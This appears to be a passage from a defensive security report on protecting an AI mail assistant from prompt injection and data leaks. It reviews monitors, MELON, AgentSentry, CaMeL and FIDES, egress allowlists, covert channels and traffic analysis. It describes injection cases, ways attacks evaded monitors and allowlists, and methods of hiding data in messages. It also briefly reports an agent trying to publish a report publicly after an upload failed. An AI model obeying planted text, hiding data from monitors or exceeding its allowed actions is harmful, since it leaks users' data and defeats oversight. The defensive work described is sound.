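Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack tools, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each one, check whether it is already known, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team. Software then generates variants, and Google uses some to train its defences and the rest to test them.

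Retraining takes time, so Google first uses quicker fixes. A central policy system controls rules such as when to ask the user for confirmation, how to clean up web addresses and which tools an agent may use in sequence. Staff can change these rules, or block a particular text pattern, without waiting for a new model. Phrase matching suits this job because it only has to stop a known attack for a short while. Google then retrains its classifiers, rewrites the instructions for its judge models and trains Gemini itself to ignore planted commands. It measures the effect of a change by running simulated attacks on the products with and without the new defence.

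Gavish gives no results from these comparisons and doesn't say how long a typical fix takes. Testing with Google's generated variants could also show that a classifier has learned the known attacks without showing how it would handle a new kind. Liu's work on PIGuard illustrates this problem. PIGuard's training data contained none of the BIPIA attacks in Liu's main test, but both sets came from the same source, and PIGuard's high score did not carry over to other tests. Google's human testers and outside researchers are a better check on how a classifier handles new kinds of attack.

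Customers can use such updates to recheck text their assistants have already received. If the manufacturer has kept that text, it can run each new version of its own screen over the past few months of mail. This may reveal an attack that the old version missed, along with the task number that shows what the assistant did next.

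## Checking the agent's actions against the user's request

A screen can miss planted text if its wording is new or it arrives by a route nobody screens. But planted text usually causes a leak by making the agent act, and every tool call must go through the harness before it runs. The harness can therefore hold a call and check whether it follows from the user's request, regardless of what the agent has read.

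### An email the request does not explain

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the mail assistant only for a summary of the unread mail. The assistant reads a newsletter, a supplier's price quote, a colleague's question about a meeting, a message from a stranger and a delivery notice. The screen flags none of them. The model then outputs a call to email the supplier's prices to an address that appears only in the stranger's message.

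The harness hasn't run the call yet, so the call can still be stopped. A monitor model could judge whether writing a summary requires sending any email. Rerunning the step with changed input could show whether the email depends on the manager's request or on the stranger's message. A system that labels data could check who wrote the text in the context and who may read the prices.

### Comparing the call with the task

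Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation describes an open-source monitor that reads an agent's reasoning while the agent works and flags signs that it has departed from the user's goal. The monitor is a general language model that Meta prompts with a few worked examples, so it needs no special training. It belongs to the same toolkit as Prompt Guard. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the toolkit's paper, presents real-time monitoring as a final layer of defence.

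In the mail assistant, such a monitor would receive the request for a summary, the assistant's reasoning and the proposed email. It should flag the email, because summarising five messages doesn't require sending any. The decision would be harder if the manager had also asked the assistant to answer routine messages. Sending mail would then be part of the job, and the monitor would have to determine whether this recipient should receive these prices.

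A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may also read text that an attacker has influenced. Google reduces this risk in Chrome's browsing agent by using a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which sees only metadata about a proposed action and can veto it. After a veto, the critic gives the planning model feedback for another attempt, and Google says the planner can return control to the user if it fails repeatedly. However, a critic that saw an email's recipient but not its text could block a message to a stranger without being able to detect that a reply to a genuine supplier contained a competitor's prices.

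Claude Code's auto mode also uses a classifier to check each tool call. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. That information matters because an upload can be routine or a leak, depending on where it goes.

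The classifier also catches mistakes that involve no attacker. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked it. The test in which all 720 injection attempts failed is weaker evidence for the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded.

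### Running the step again

When planted text takes over an agent, the agent's next action depends less on what the user asked. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by running each step twice on the same retrieved text, once with the user's real request and once with a fixed, neutral request that normally needs no tools. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the user's request probably didn't cause it, and MELON stops the agent.

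For the mail assistant, the neutral run over the same five messages should produce no tool calls. MELON would flag an email to the stranger if it appeared in both runs, even if the texts differed, because it compares only the recipients of emails. It also keeps the neutral run's earlier calls for comparison, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's.

The researchers tested MELON on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The most effective of four kinds of attack succeeded 51% of the time without MELON and 1% with it. But the agent also completed the user's task less often, in 33% of cases instead of 54%, because MELON ends the whole task when it raises an alarm.

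MELON also stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably count these as real security risks, but a mail assistant that answers routine mail acts on outside messages in much the same way. A supplier's question about a delivery date could produce the same reply with or without the manager's request.

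### How AgentSentry looks for the cause

AgentSentry, first published in February 2026, also tests what happens when the request stays the same and the suspicious text disappears. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe the following procedure:

1. Each time a tool returns something, the system saves the context and records the action the agent proposes next, without running it.
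2. It repeats the step with a fixed question in place of the user's request. The question asks whether the retrieved text tries to direct the agent. If so, the model has to quote the passage and, where there is one, name the action it leads to.
3. The system cuts the quoted passages and keeps the rest of the text.
4. It repeats both runs with the cleaned text, again without running any tool call.
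5. It compares the proposed actions and decides whether to raise an alarm.
6. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. The system lets a new action through only if company policy allows it and trusted data or the remaining text supports its details, such as the recipient.

For the email with the supplier's prices, the four runs might look like this:

| Request | Messages | Result |
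|---|---|---|
| The manager's | As received | Proposes emailing the prices to the stranger |
| The fixed question | As received | Quotes a passage from the stranger's message and names the same email |
| The manager's | Cleaned | Writes the summary |
| The fixed question | Cleaned | Finds no instructions |

AgentSentry turns these results into two scores. Let p be the share of runs that propose a given action. The first score uses the manager's request and the pending email:

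S_L = p(as received) − p(cleaned) = 1 − 0 = 1

S_M is the same difference for the fixed question and the action it revealed, also 1 here. The system raises an alarm when both scores are above zero. If the email had still appeared after the cleaning, S_L would have been 0, suggesting that the manager's request or something left in the messages explained the email.

Two further rules deal with slower attacks. The first checks whether the agent's actions depend less on the request and more on the retrieved text over three successive steps. The second records an action that a planted passage called for and raises an alarm if the agent proposes it a few steps later.

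In an example from the paper, a user asked an agent to schedule a lunch. A calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread mail, forward it and delete the evidence. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the lunch event. The fixed question had already revealed the planted passage, but the agent still proposed both actions when the passage was removed, so AgentSentry raised no alarm. Next the agent proposed reading the unread mail. It no longer proposed this when the passage was removed, so AgentSentry stopped the action, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

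Zhang and colleagues ran 949 AgentDojo attacks against each of three models protected by AgentSentry, and none succeeded. With that many attempts, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 0.39%. AgentSentry also intervened in 2 to 5 of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. On office tasks under attack, one model completed 92% of what users wanted when it continued from cleaned text, compared with 55% when the system stopped at the alarm.

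The results were worse in harder tests. In longer workflows, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless workflows. The researchers also designed attacks against AgentSentry's mechanism. Of the 19 that worked on an unprotected agent, 2 got past the defence. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so AgentSentry had no instruction to remove. This is a serious gap for a purchasing department, because false changes of contact details are a familiar kind of fraud.

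AgentSentry also slows the agent down. Harmless tasks took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens. Two of the three models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, are old. Newer models follow fewer planted instructions, so AgentSentry would prevent fewer attacks on them while adding about the same overhead.

### Labels and fixed rules

Monitors and reruns both rely on a model's behaviour, which an attacker may be able to influence. Information-flow control relies on labels instead. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and applies a fixed rule before each tool call. The wording of an email can't change the rule. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, apply this old idea from computer security to agents.

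*CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor to CaMeL, explains how CaMeL divides the work. One model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but can't call tools or send instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

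With CaMeL, the agent would never send the unexplained email. The program for the manager's request would fetch the unread mail, pass it to the quarantined model and display the summary. It would contain no step that sends mail, and the stranger's message couldn't add one.

This protection is strongest when the task can be planned in advance. A request like "answer anything routine" is harder to plan because the right steps depend on what the messages contain. Even for simple tasks, the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's output format to do a reasonable amount of useful work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some features of the language make it difficult to give strong guarantees about how data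 flows.

FIDES lets the agent plan one step at a time, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain. Each item has a label saying whether its source is trusted and another listing who may read it. Anything derived from several items counts as untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. In the mail assistant, the manager and the supplier may read the price quote, while the manager and the stranger may read the stranger's message. For a text based on both, the permitted readers are:

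{manager, supplier} ∩ {manager, stranger} = {manager}

FIDES can enforce two rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send information only if every recipient is on that information's list of permitted readers. The proposed email breaks both rules.

On its own, the rule about consequential actions would stop all outgoing mail once the assistant had read one message from an outsider. FIDES avoids some of these blocks by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. A separate model without tools can summarise the hidden text or answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it contains a meeting request. A company might let a yes-or-no answer influence an action, since an attacker can do little with a single bit.

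### What the rules guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that a system of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that private data can't flow directly into anything an unauthorised person can see. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer might infer from which tools the agent uses, the order it uses them in, or the timing and size of its network traffic.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels and on every tool call going through the check. FIDES treats the user's request, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions as trustworthy. It infers an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the check can make the same wrong decision every time. For example, GitHub's labels mark files in private repositories as trusted, which would be wrong for a file an employee had copied from a stranger.

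In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. However, FIDES completed only 41% to 59% of harmless tasks, depending on the application, compared with 70% to 99% for the plain agent. Some of these failures were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Others came from the model's mistakes in handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models.

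### From research to products

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Users have to switch this version on, and it covers only selected tools.

The same article gives an example that resembles the manufacturer's situation. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. The agent might send them to Marco. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read its draft, so the rule stops the reply and leaves the decision to Alex. Nobody planted an instruction in these emails, so reader labels can also catch the kind of careless disclosure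 that *AgentCIScope* measured, as long as the labels show who is entitled to the information.

*CaMeLoT* extends the approach with temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of steps, so software can check a plan before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends it to groups of agents that exchange messages, and *Flowsh* (2026) to agents that work through a command line. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also describes Agent-Sentry (a different system from AgentSentry), which tracks whether untrusted sources influence the sensitive details of a tool call.

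*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that they largely lacked fixed-rule enforcement of this kind. They relied on the user's approval or on a model that reviews actions, and users often had little control over how that model decides. Customers who want information-flow control today will mostly have to build it into their own agents.

### What the methods cost and what they miss

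Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on the same AgentDojo tasks. One was Task Shield, a monitor that blocks steps that don't serve the user's objective. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 78.4% | 0% |
| Task Shield | 4.9% | 71.1% | 22.7% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 56.7% | 23.7% |
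| AgentSentry | 0% | 76.3% | 2.1% |

AgentSentry's developers ran this comparison, so AgentSentry's lead needs independent confirmation. MELON interrupted 9.3% of harmless tasks in its own developers' test, much less than in this comparison. The comparison didn't include FIDES, which completed about 50% of harmless tasks on average across the four applications in its developers' test, compared with 84% for the plain agent. That loss is larger than any in the table.

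A monitor probably takes the least computation of these methods. Anthropic says its classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call. MELON and AgentSentry each roughly double the number of model calls. FIDES needs extra calls to its separate model, but the staff time it requires may be a bigger burden. To add an outside service to Microsoft's experimental system, someone has to describe each tool's output, write code that assigns its labels, and choose or write a policy for it.

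None of these methods deals well with a false summary. Suppose the stranger's message makes the assistant leave the supplier's quote out of the summary, without sending anything. A monitor that checks only tool calls would have nothing to examine. Zhu and colleagues analysed 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 73% worked through the agent's written answer. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make FIDES produce an empty summary without breaking a rule. A stricter rule requiring trusted content could prevent this, but the assistant could then no longer pass on summaries of outsiders' mail.

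AgentSentry can sometimes help when an attack changes only the agent's answer. In one test, text planted in hotel reviews made an unprotected agent recommend a particular hotel, although its tool calls were all normal. AgentSentry found and removed the text, and the recommendation disappeared. It would not have corrected a review that lied about the hotel. A list of the messages the mail assistant read, shown beside its summary, would at least let the manager notice an omission.

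An answer can also leak data without a tool call, as in the EchoLeak attack, which used an image address. The harness therefore has to check answers before displaying them. Microsoft suggests treating any link to a site outside an approved list as a public channel, so that the rules for outgoing data apply to it.

### Asking the user

A company can also have a person approve each consequential action. A manager who asked for a summary should recognise that it doesn't require an email to a stranger. But people stop reading approval requests when they see too many.

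Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by showing 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous one in an approval prompt partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop in rejections later in a session, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

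In everyday use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. However, they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security.

Other research supports the finding. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 incidents, actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

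The content of an approval prompt therefore matters as well as the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show only a one-line raw command. Microsoft's alternative asks the user only when an action would break a rule, and shows where the untrusted text came from and who would newly receive the data. The mail assistant could then tell the manager that it is about to send a supplier's prices to an address found only in a stranger's message. A manager who had asked for a summary would have good reason to refuse.

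## Watching outgoing data, including leaks spread over time

Checks on tool calls can be wrong, and some leaks don't involve a tool call. But stolen data always has to leave the system before an attacker can use it, so outgoing requests are worth watching even if the company already screens incoming text. Checking the answer on the user's screen is much less useful, because a silent leak doesn't show there.

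### What the user's answer shows

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how often this happens with a simple agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their own machines. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The harness fetched the page and added its text to a context that already held a fake secret. Instructions planted in the page told the agent to send the secret to the researchers' server, which recorded any request it received.

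The researchers planted the instructions in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total. Requests reached the server in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of these successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed nearly all of them. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. That result is of limited use to a defender, because a real company doesn't know the attacker's address in advance.

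Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by putting the secret directly in the context and giving the model few standing instructions, so the 88.1% is not an estimate for products in use. They tested only one model but argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because those models follow instructions better. Anthropic's recent results with auto mode off suggest the opposite. The 95% is more relevant to other agents, since any agent can act in one step and write its answer in another.

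Splitting the secret made individual requests look more innocent. The share of runs in which the first outgoing request contained sensitive data fell from 0.967 to 0.263. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the server in about 77% of runs with splitting, compared with 99% of runs without it, and the researchers don't report how often all four pieces arrived. The 0.263 figure also needs some caution because the paper gives a lower one, 0.158, for the first three requests together. Under the paper's own definition, that figure can't be lower, since the three requests include the first.

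### Which defences stopped the requests

Lan and colleagues also tested several defences, with 30 runs each, against the version of the attack that sends the whole secret at once:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
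| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 0% |

The list of allowed domains produced the most convincing result. The agent tried to send the secret every time, and the list blocked it every time without relying on the model's judgement. However, the researchers chose an attacker domain that was clearly not on the list. The block on suspicious addresses was tested under easier conditions than a real attack, because the researchers' server address contained one of the forbidden words.

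The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret. A filter acts after the model has written a request, so it shouldn't change how often the model tries to leak data. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was on, but they don't explain how information about the filter could have reached it. Since the agent made no attempts in those runs, we can't tell what the filter would have caught. Even a defence that fails almost 10% of the time could plausibly produce no failures in thirty runs. None of these tests covered a secret sent in pieces.

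### Restricting where data can go

A list of allowed destinations comes first because it doesn't depend on recognising sensitive data. But an approved domain is safe only if an attacker can't receive data there, and several companies have misjudged this. Willison describes a January 2026 demonstration against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. By default, Cowork could contact only listed domains, but these included Anthropic's own API, where an attacker can also have an account. In the same month, researchers showed that Superhuman, an AI mail application, could be made to send the contents of dozens of emails to an online form on an approved Google domain. In 2025, the list for Salesforce's agent still included an expired domain, which researchers were able to register themselves.

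For each domain on its list, the manufacturer should therefore check who owns it, whether outsiders can have accounts or publish forms there, and whether it forwards requests elsewhere. If a service allows it, the manufacturer should approve only its own account rather than the whole domain. The software that enforces the list can also fail. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation, could let an agent send data outside the approved networks.

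OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two more reasons why lists of trusted sites are not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so checking only the first domain can miss the real destination. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

ChatGPT therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, which it builds without access to users' conversations. The agent can automatically load any address in the index. Otherwise, the agent has to look for another source, or the user sees a warning before anything loads. An address newly created to contain a private detail is unlikely to be in the index. The manufacturer couldn't easily build such an index, but it can ask vendors whether their agents have a comparable check and which features use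 it.

### Inspecting the whole request

The next check covers the whole request, including the complete address after any redirects, the recipient, the text and the attachments. Ordinary DLP can miss a secret that the agent has reworded or split. The harness has an advantage over DLP because it can check the request for overlaps with private text the agent has just read.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

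The company can also specify what a routine request should contain. When the mail assistant looks up a delivery, the shipping site needs only a tracking number that matches one of the manufacturer's orders. The harness can hold a request that contains anything else, even if nobody can tell what the extra text means. This won't work for replies to suppliers, which have no fixed form, so information-flow labels suit those better.

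### Links and images that load by themselves

Some outgoing requests involve no tool call because other software makes them. Link previews are one example, and the security company PromptArmor names Telegram and Slack among the chat applications that create them. According to Willison (2024), an application that posts to Slack can switch off previews of links and media in its own messages. The company running the application can test this setting by posting a harmless link to a server whose log it can read.

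A message to the user can also leak data, even though the user already has access to that data. In May 2026, Willison described a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside servers, and opening an email sent a request to those servers. These requests could leak data, including download links for the user's files. A system that allows messages to internal recipients without approval should therefore also prevent those messages from loading outside content.

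The tools that staff use to investigate alarms need the same protection. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs unpatched data exfiltration* describes a leak through the page where developers read their application's logs. The application had blocked an image in a response and flagged the response for review. When the developer opened the response in the log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and the data leaked. A log viewer should show an agent's output as plain text.

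### Adding up small transfers

Even a careful check on each request can miss a slow leak. Suppose a hijacked mail assistant sends a shipping site ten requests a day, each containing 20 characters of the order sheet. Each piece is about as long as a tracking number, so a limit on request length would not stop it. After 20 days, the site would have received 4,000 characters, which could be the whole sheet.

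The company can detect leaks spread over time by keeping a running total of the data each agent sends to each destination. The total should include only data that the agent's task doesn't explain, because a busy purchasing department sends shipping sites many genuine tracking numbers. If the software excludes every number that matches an order, the total for a shipping site should stay close to zero, and growth over several days is worth investigating. The company should also total each agent's traffic across all destinations and each destination's traffic across all agents, in case a leak involves several agents or destinations.

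These totals are small and contain no private text, so the manufacturer can keep them for a year even if it deletes the text of emails after a few months. If the agent runs in someone else's cloud, the manufacturer still needs the provider's cooperation to collect them.

An attacker who knows a fixed limit can stay below it, and the same is true of alarms on unusual volume. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends treating repeated activity just under a quota as a warning sign. In its example, an attacker sends a customer-support agent 10,000 slightly different prompts to piece together a confidential tax audit from answers that each reveal little. The monitor would look for usage that keeps approaching the quota without exceeding it, and for long runs of nearly identical prompts. Some legitimate automated jobs also run close to their quotas, so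 this sign should be confirmed by checking the content of the requests.

### How much one message can carry

Limiting the number of requests reduces the damage. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024), ChatGPT could open only ten web addresses per prompt, which limited the demonstrated leak to ten characters per prompt. To compare such limits, a defender needs a common unit, such as the bit from information theory.

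If a receiver can distinguish N possible messages, one choice among them carries at most

log₂ N bits

A choice between two possible messages can carry 1 bit, a choice among eight can carry 3, and a choice among 1,024 can carry 10. Together, k choices among N messages carry at most k × log₂ N bits. If each of the ten characters in the ChatGPT demonstration could take 64 values, one prompt could leak up to 10 × 6 = 60 bits. At that rate, five prompts would be enough to steal a 256-bit key, so the cap on requests would slow the theft but not prevent it.

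The formula also gives the leak that remains after a company restricts an agent to public addresses. An agent that may open any of 1,024 public pages on a site can't put a secret into an address, but its choice of page can still reveal up to 10 bits to the site's owner. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* makes this point about ChatGPT's index and notes that OpenAI acknowledges it. The article still considers the index a significant improvement. It suggests that the harness return a stored copy or refuse the visit when an agent requests the same address twice in a session, which reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it.

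N has to include every difference the receiver can observe, including the order and timing of messages and whether a message arrives at all. If an agent can choose whether to send a message, the receiver can learn one bit from that choice, even if the message's content is fixed. No monitor can therefore guarantee zero leakage from an agent that is free to communicate.

### A monitor for hidden data

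Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, accepts this one-bit minimum and tries to measure and reduce covert-channel capacity above it. A covert channel hides data in a message that looks ordinary and goes to an approved recipient. The data might be in invisible characters, the choice between two synonyms or the time between messages. Checking domains against a list or searching for passwords would not find it.

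Metere's design sends all outgoing text through one checkpoint, which processes it in roughly this order:

1. It removes invisible characters and puts the text into a standard form.
2. It looks for known secrets and estimates the largest number of hidden bits the text could contain.
3. It replaces optional choices, such as spacing and synonyms, with standard ones, so that the choices no longer carry information.
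4. It charges the estimate to an allowance for that destination, which refills at a fixed rate. Once the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.
5. In the strictest setting, it releases messages at fixed intervals, so that their timing carries no information.

If a step crashes while it can block messages, the monitor cancels the message. Image and sound files go through a separate check. Those with a valid signature from an approved program pass unchanged. The monitor slightly alters the rest to destroy any data hidden in them, because software can't reliably distinguish an ordinary recording from one that encodes data.

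To test the design, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide data and matching ones that try to recover it. Each trial hid a random secret, passed the message through the monitor and compared the recovered bits with the originals. If X is a hidden bit and Y the recovered one, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of x and y, and p is how often each value or combination occurs. The result is 1 if the receiver always recovers the right bit and 0 if the receiver can only guess.

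With its default settings, the monitor reduced the capacity of the text and timing channels by 60.2% on average. It closed the channels it could remove without changing anything a reader sees. It flagged four others in every trial but left them fully open, because blocking them might also disrupt legitimate messages. When every step was set to enforce, the reduction was 100%. Rounding the send times had left about a fifth of the timing channel open, and only releasing messages at fixed intervals closed it.

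One of the 15 methods still worked in a limited form. It uses the overall brightness of an image, which the monitor can't standardise completely without ruining the picture. By default, the monitor allows eight brightness levels, which limits this method to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image.

The 100% applies only to the methods Metere tested, and he was testing his own company's product, Enclawed. Data hidden in a different way might still get through. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many ordinary business messages the strictest setting would delay, cancel or reword. A purchasing manager might accept a one-minute delay, but would probably object if the software reworded a contract offer.

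The manufacturer would also still need to check what messages openly say, because the monitor's rewriting is supposed to preserve meaning. A sentence that tells a supplier a competitor's price would still contain that price after rewriting. The manufacturer could install such a monitor only around an agent whose outgoing messages it controls.

### A budget for a 256-bit key

A defender can use the remaining capacity to estimate how long a theft would take. At 1 bit an hour, a 256-bit key takes 256 hours, just under 11 days. The time changes in proportion to the capacity:

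| Remaining capacity | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|
| 10 bits an hour | 26 hours |
| 1 bit an hour | 10.7 days |
| 0.1 bits an hour | 107 days |

Whether 11 days is long enough to protect the key depends on how often the company replaces it. If the company replaced it weekly, the attacker would have at most 168 of the 256 bits when the key stopped working. If the company replaced it every 30 days, a leak that began on the first day would leave the attacker about 19 days to use the key. The company could prevent this by reducing the channel's capacity below about 0.36 bits an hour (256 bits divided by 720 hours) or by replacing the key more often, which is usually easier than measuring and closing obscure channels.

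Logs have to be kept long enough to cover the whole leak and the time it takes someone to notice it. If the manufacturer keeps detailed logs for seven days, an investigator who arrives as the leak ends will find only the last week of it, and the planted text that started it will be gone from the logs. A 30-day log would preserve the whole event if the investigation began within 19 days of its end.

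This calculation works for keys because a partial key is of little use and the company can replace a stolen one. A capacity limit of 1 bit an hour also helps protect a six-digit login code, which contains about 20 bits and would normally expire long before the attacker had all of it. But the limit offers almost no protection for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the manufacturer plans to drop a supplier. That fact needs only one bit, so it could leak within the first hour, and the company can't replace it. The better defence is to keep such facts out of the agent's reach. Decoy secrets can help reveal a leak that stays within the limit.

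### What encrypted traffic reveals

The leaks described so far involve an agent that sends data to the wrong place. An eavesdropper can also learn something from a user's ordinary conversation with a chatbot, without planting any instructions. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets. Many chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so both depend on the text.

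*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a question. The researchers sent 28 models 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on wordings not used in training. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision and detection rate.

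The researchers then projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that their data can't firmly establish these projections. With fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one error at most. Real traffic is also more varied. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper could observe the same person many times.

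The eavesdropper has to be able to see the traffic. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) gives the examples of a government monitoring traffic at an internet provider and someone on the same Wi-Fi. The attack reveals whether a conversation is about a chosen topic, but not what anyone wrote. Knowing the topic may be enough to harm a dissident or a company discussing a secret merger.

The researchers informed the providers in June 2025 and published in November. By then, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced protections, while some others had declined and several had not responded. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size, and Mistral does something similar. Providers can also send several tokens at a time or mix in fake packets. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models in the study, but not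 for GPT-4o mini. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, random padding reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft still considers the remaining risk no longer practical. The study's other results make this view more plausible than the small drop suggests, because the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic falls quickly when the topic is rare. For one model with a best score of 93.4%, if an eavesdropper wanted to catch a tenth of the conversations about the topic, only 2.3% of the flagged conversations would have been about it. McDonald and Bar Or warn that better methods could change Microsoft's assessment.

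The manufacturer can't detect this attack in its own logs, because an eavesdropper who only listens leaves no trace there. It can ask its AI provider whether answers are padded and whether the padding has been tested. Microsoft also suggests receiving answers all at once instead of in pieces, using a VPN, and avoiding highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks.

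## Planting decoy secrets to reveal leaks

A canary is a fake secret, such as a password or a key to an online account, that a company plants among its real data. Nobody has a reason to use it, so any attempt to do so means that someone or something has read that data and acted on it. Monitoring can only catch a leak at a point that someone watches, but an attempt to use a canary sets off an alarm whatever route the data took, even through a provider's cloud that the company can't monitor.

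Canaries also detect slow leaks. If the 256-bit key that leaks at one bit an hour is a decoy, each transfer may stay under the limit, but the thief's first attempt to use the key triggers an alarm. But the alarm comes only after the theft, and never comes if the thief doesn't use the decoy.

### Choosing and placing decoys

The kind of decoy determines what an alarm means and how often it will be false.

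| Decoy | What raises the alarm | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Key to an empty cloud account | Any attempt to use the key | An employee or coding agent finds the key and tries it |
| Web link that exists nowhere else | Any request for the address | Mail filters, link previews and agents open links |
| Password for a fake server | A login attempt on that server | An employee mistakes the server for a real one |
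| Unused email address | Any message sent to it | An employee copies it into a mailing list |

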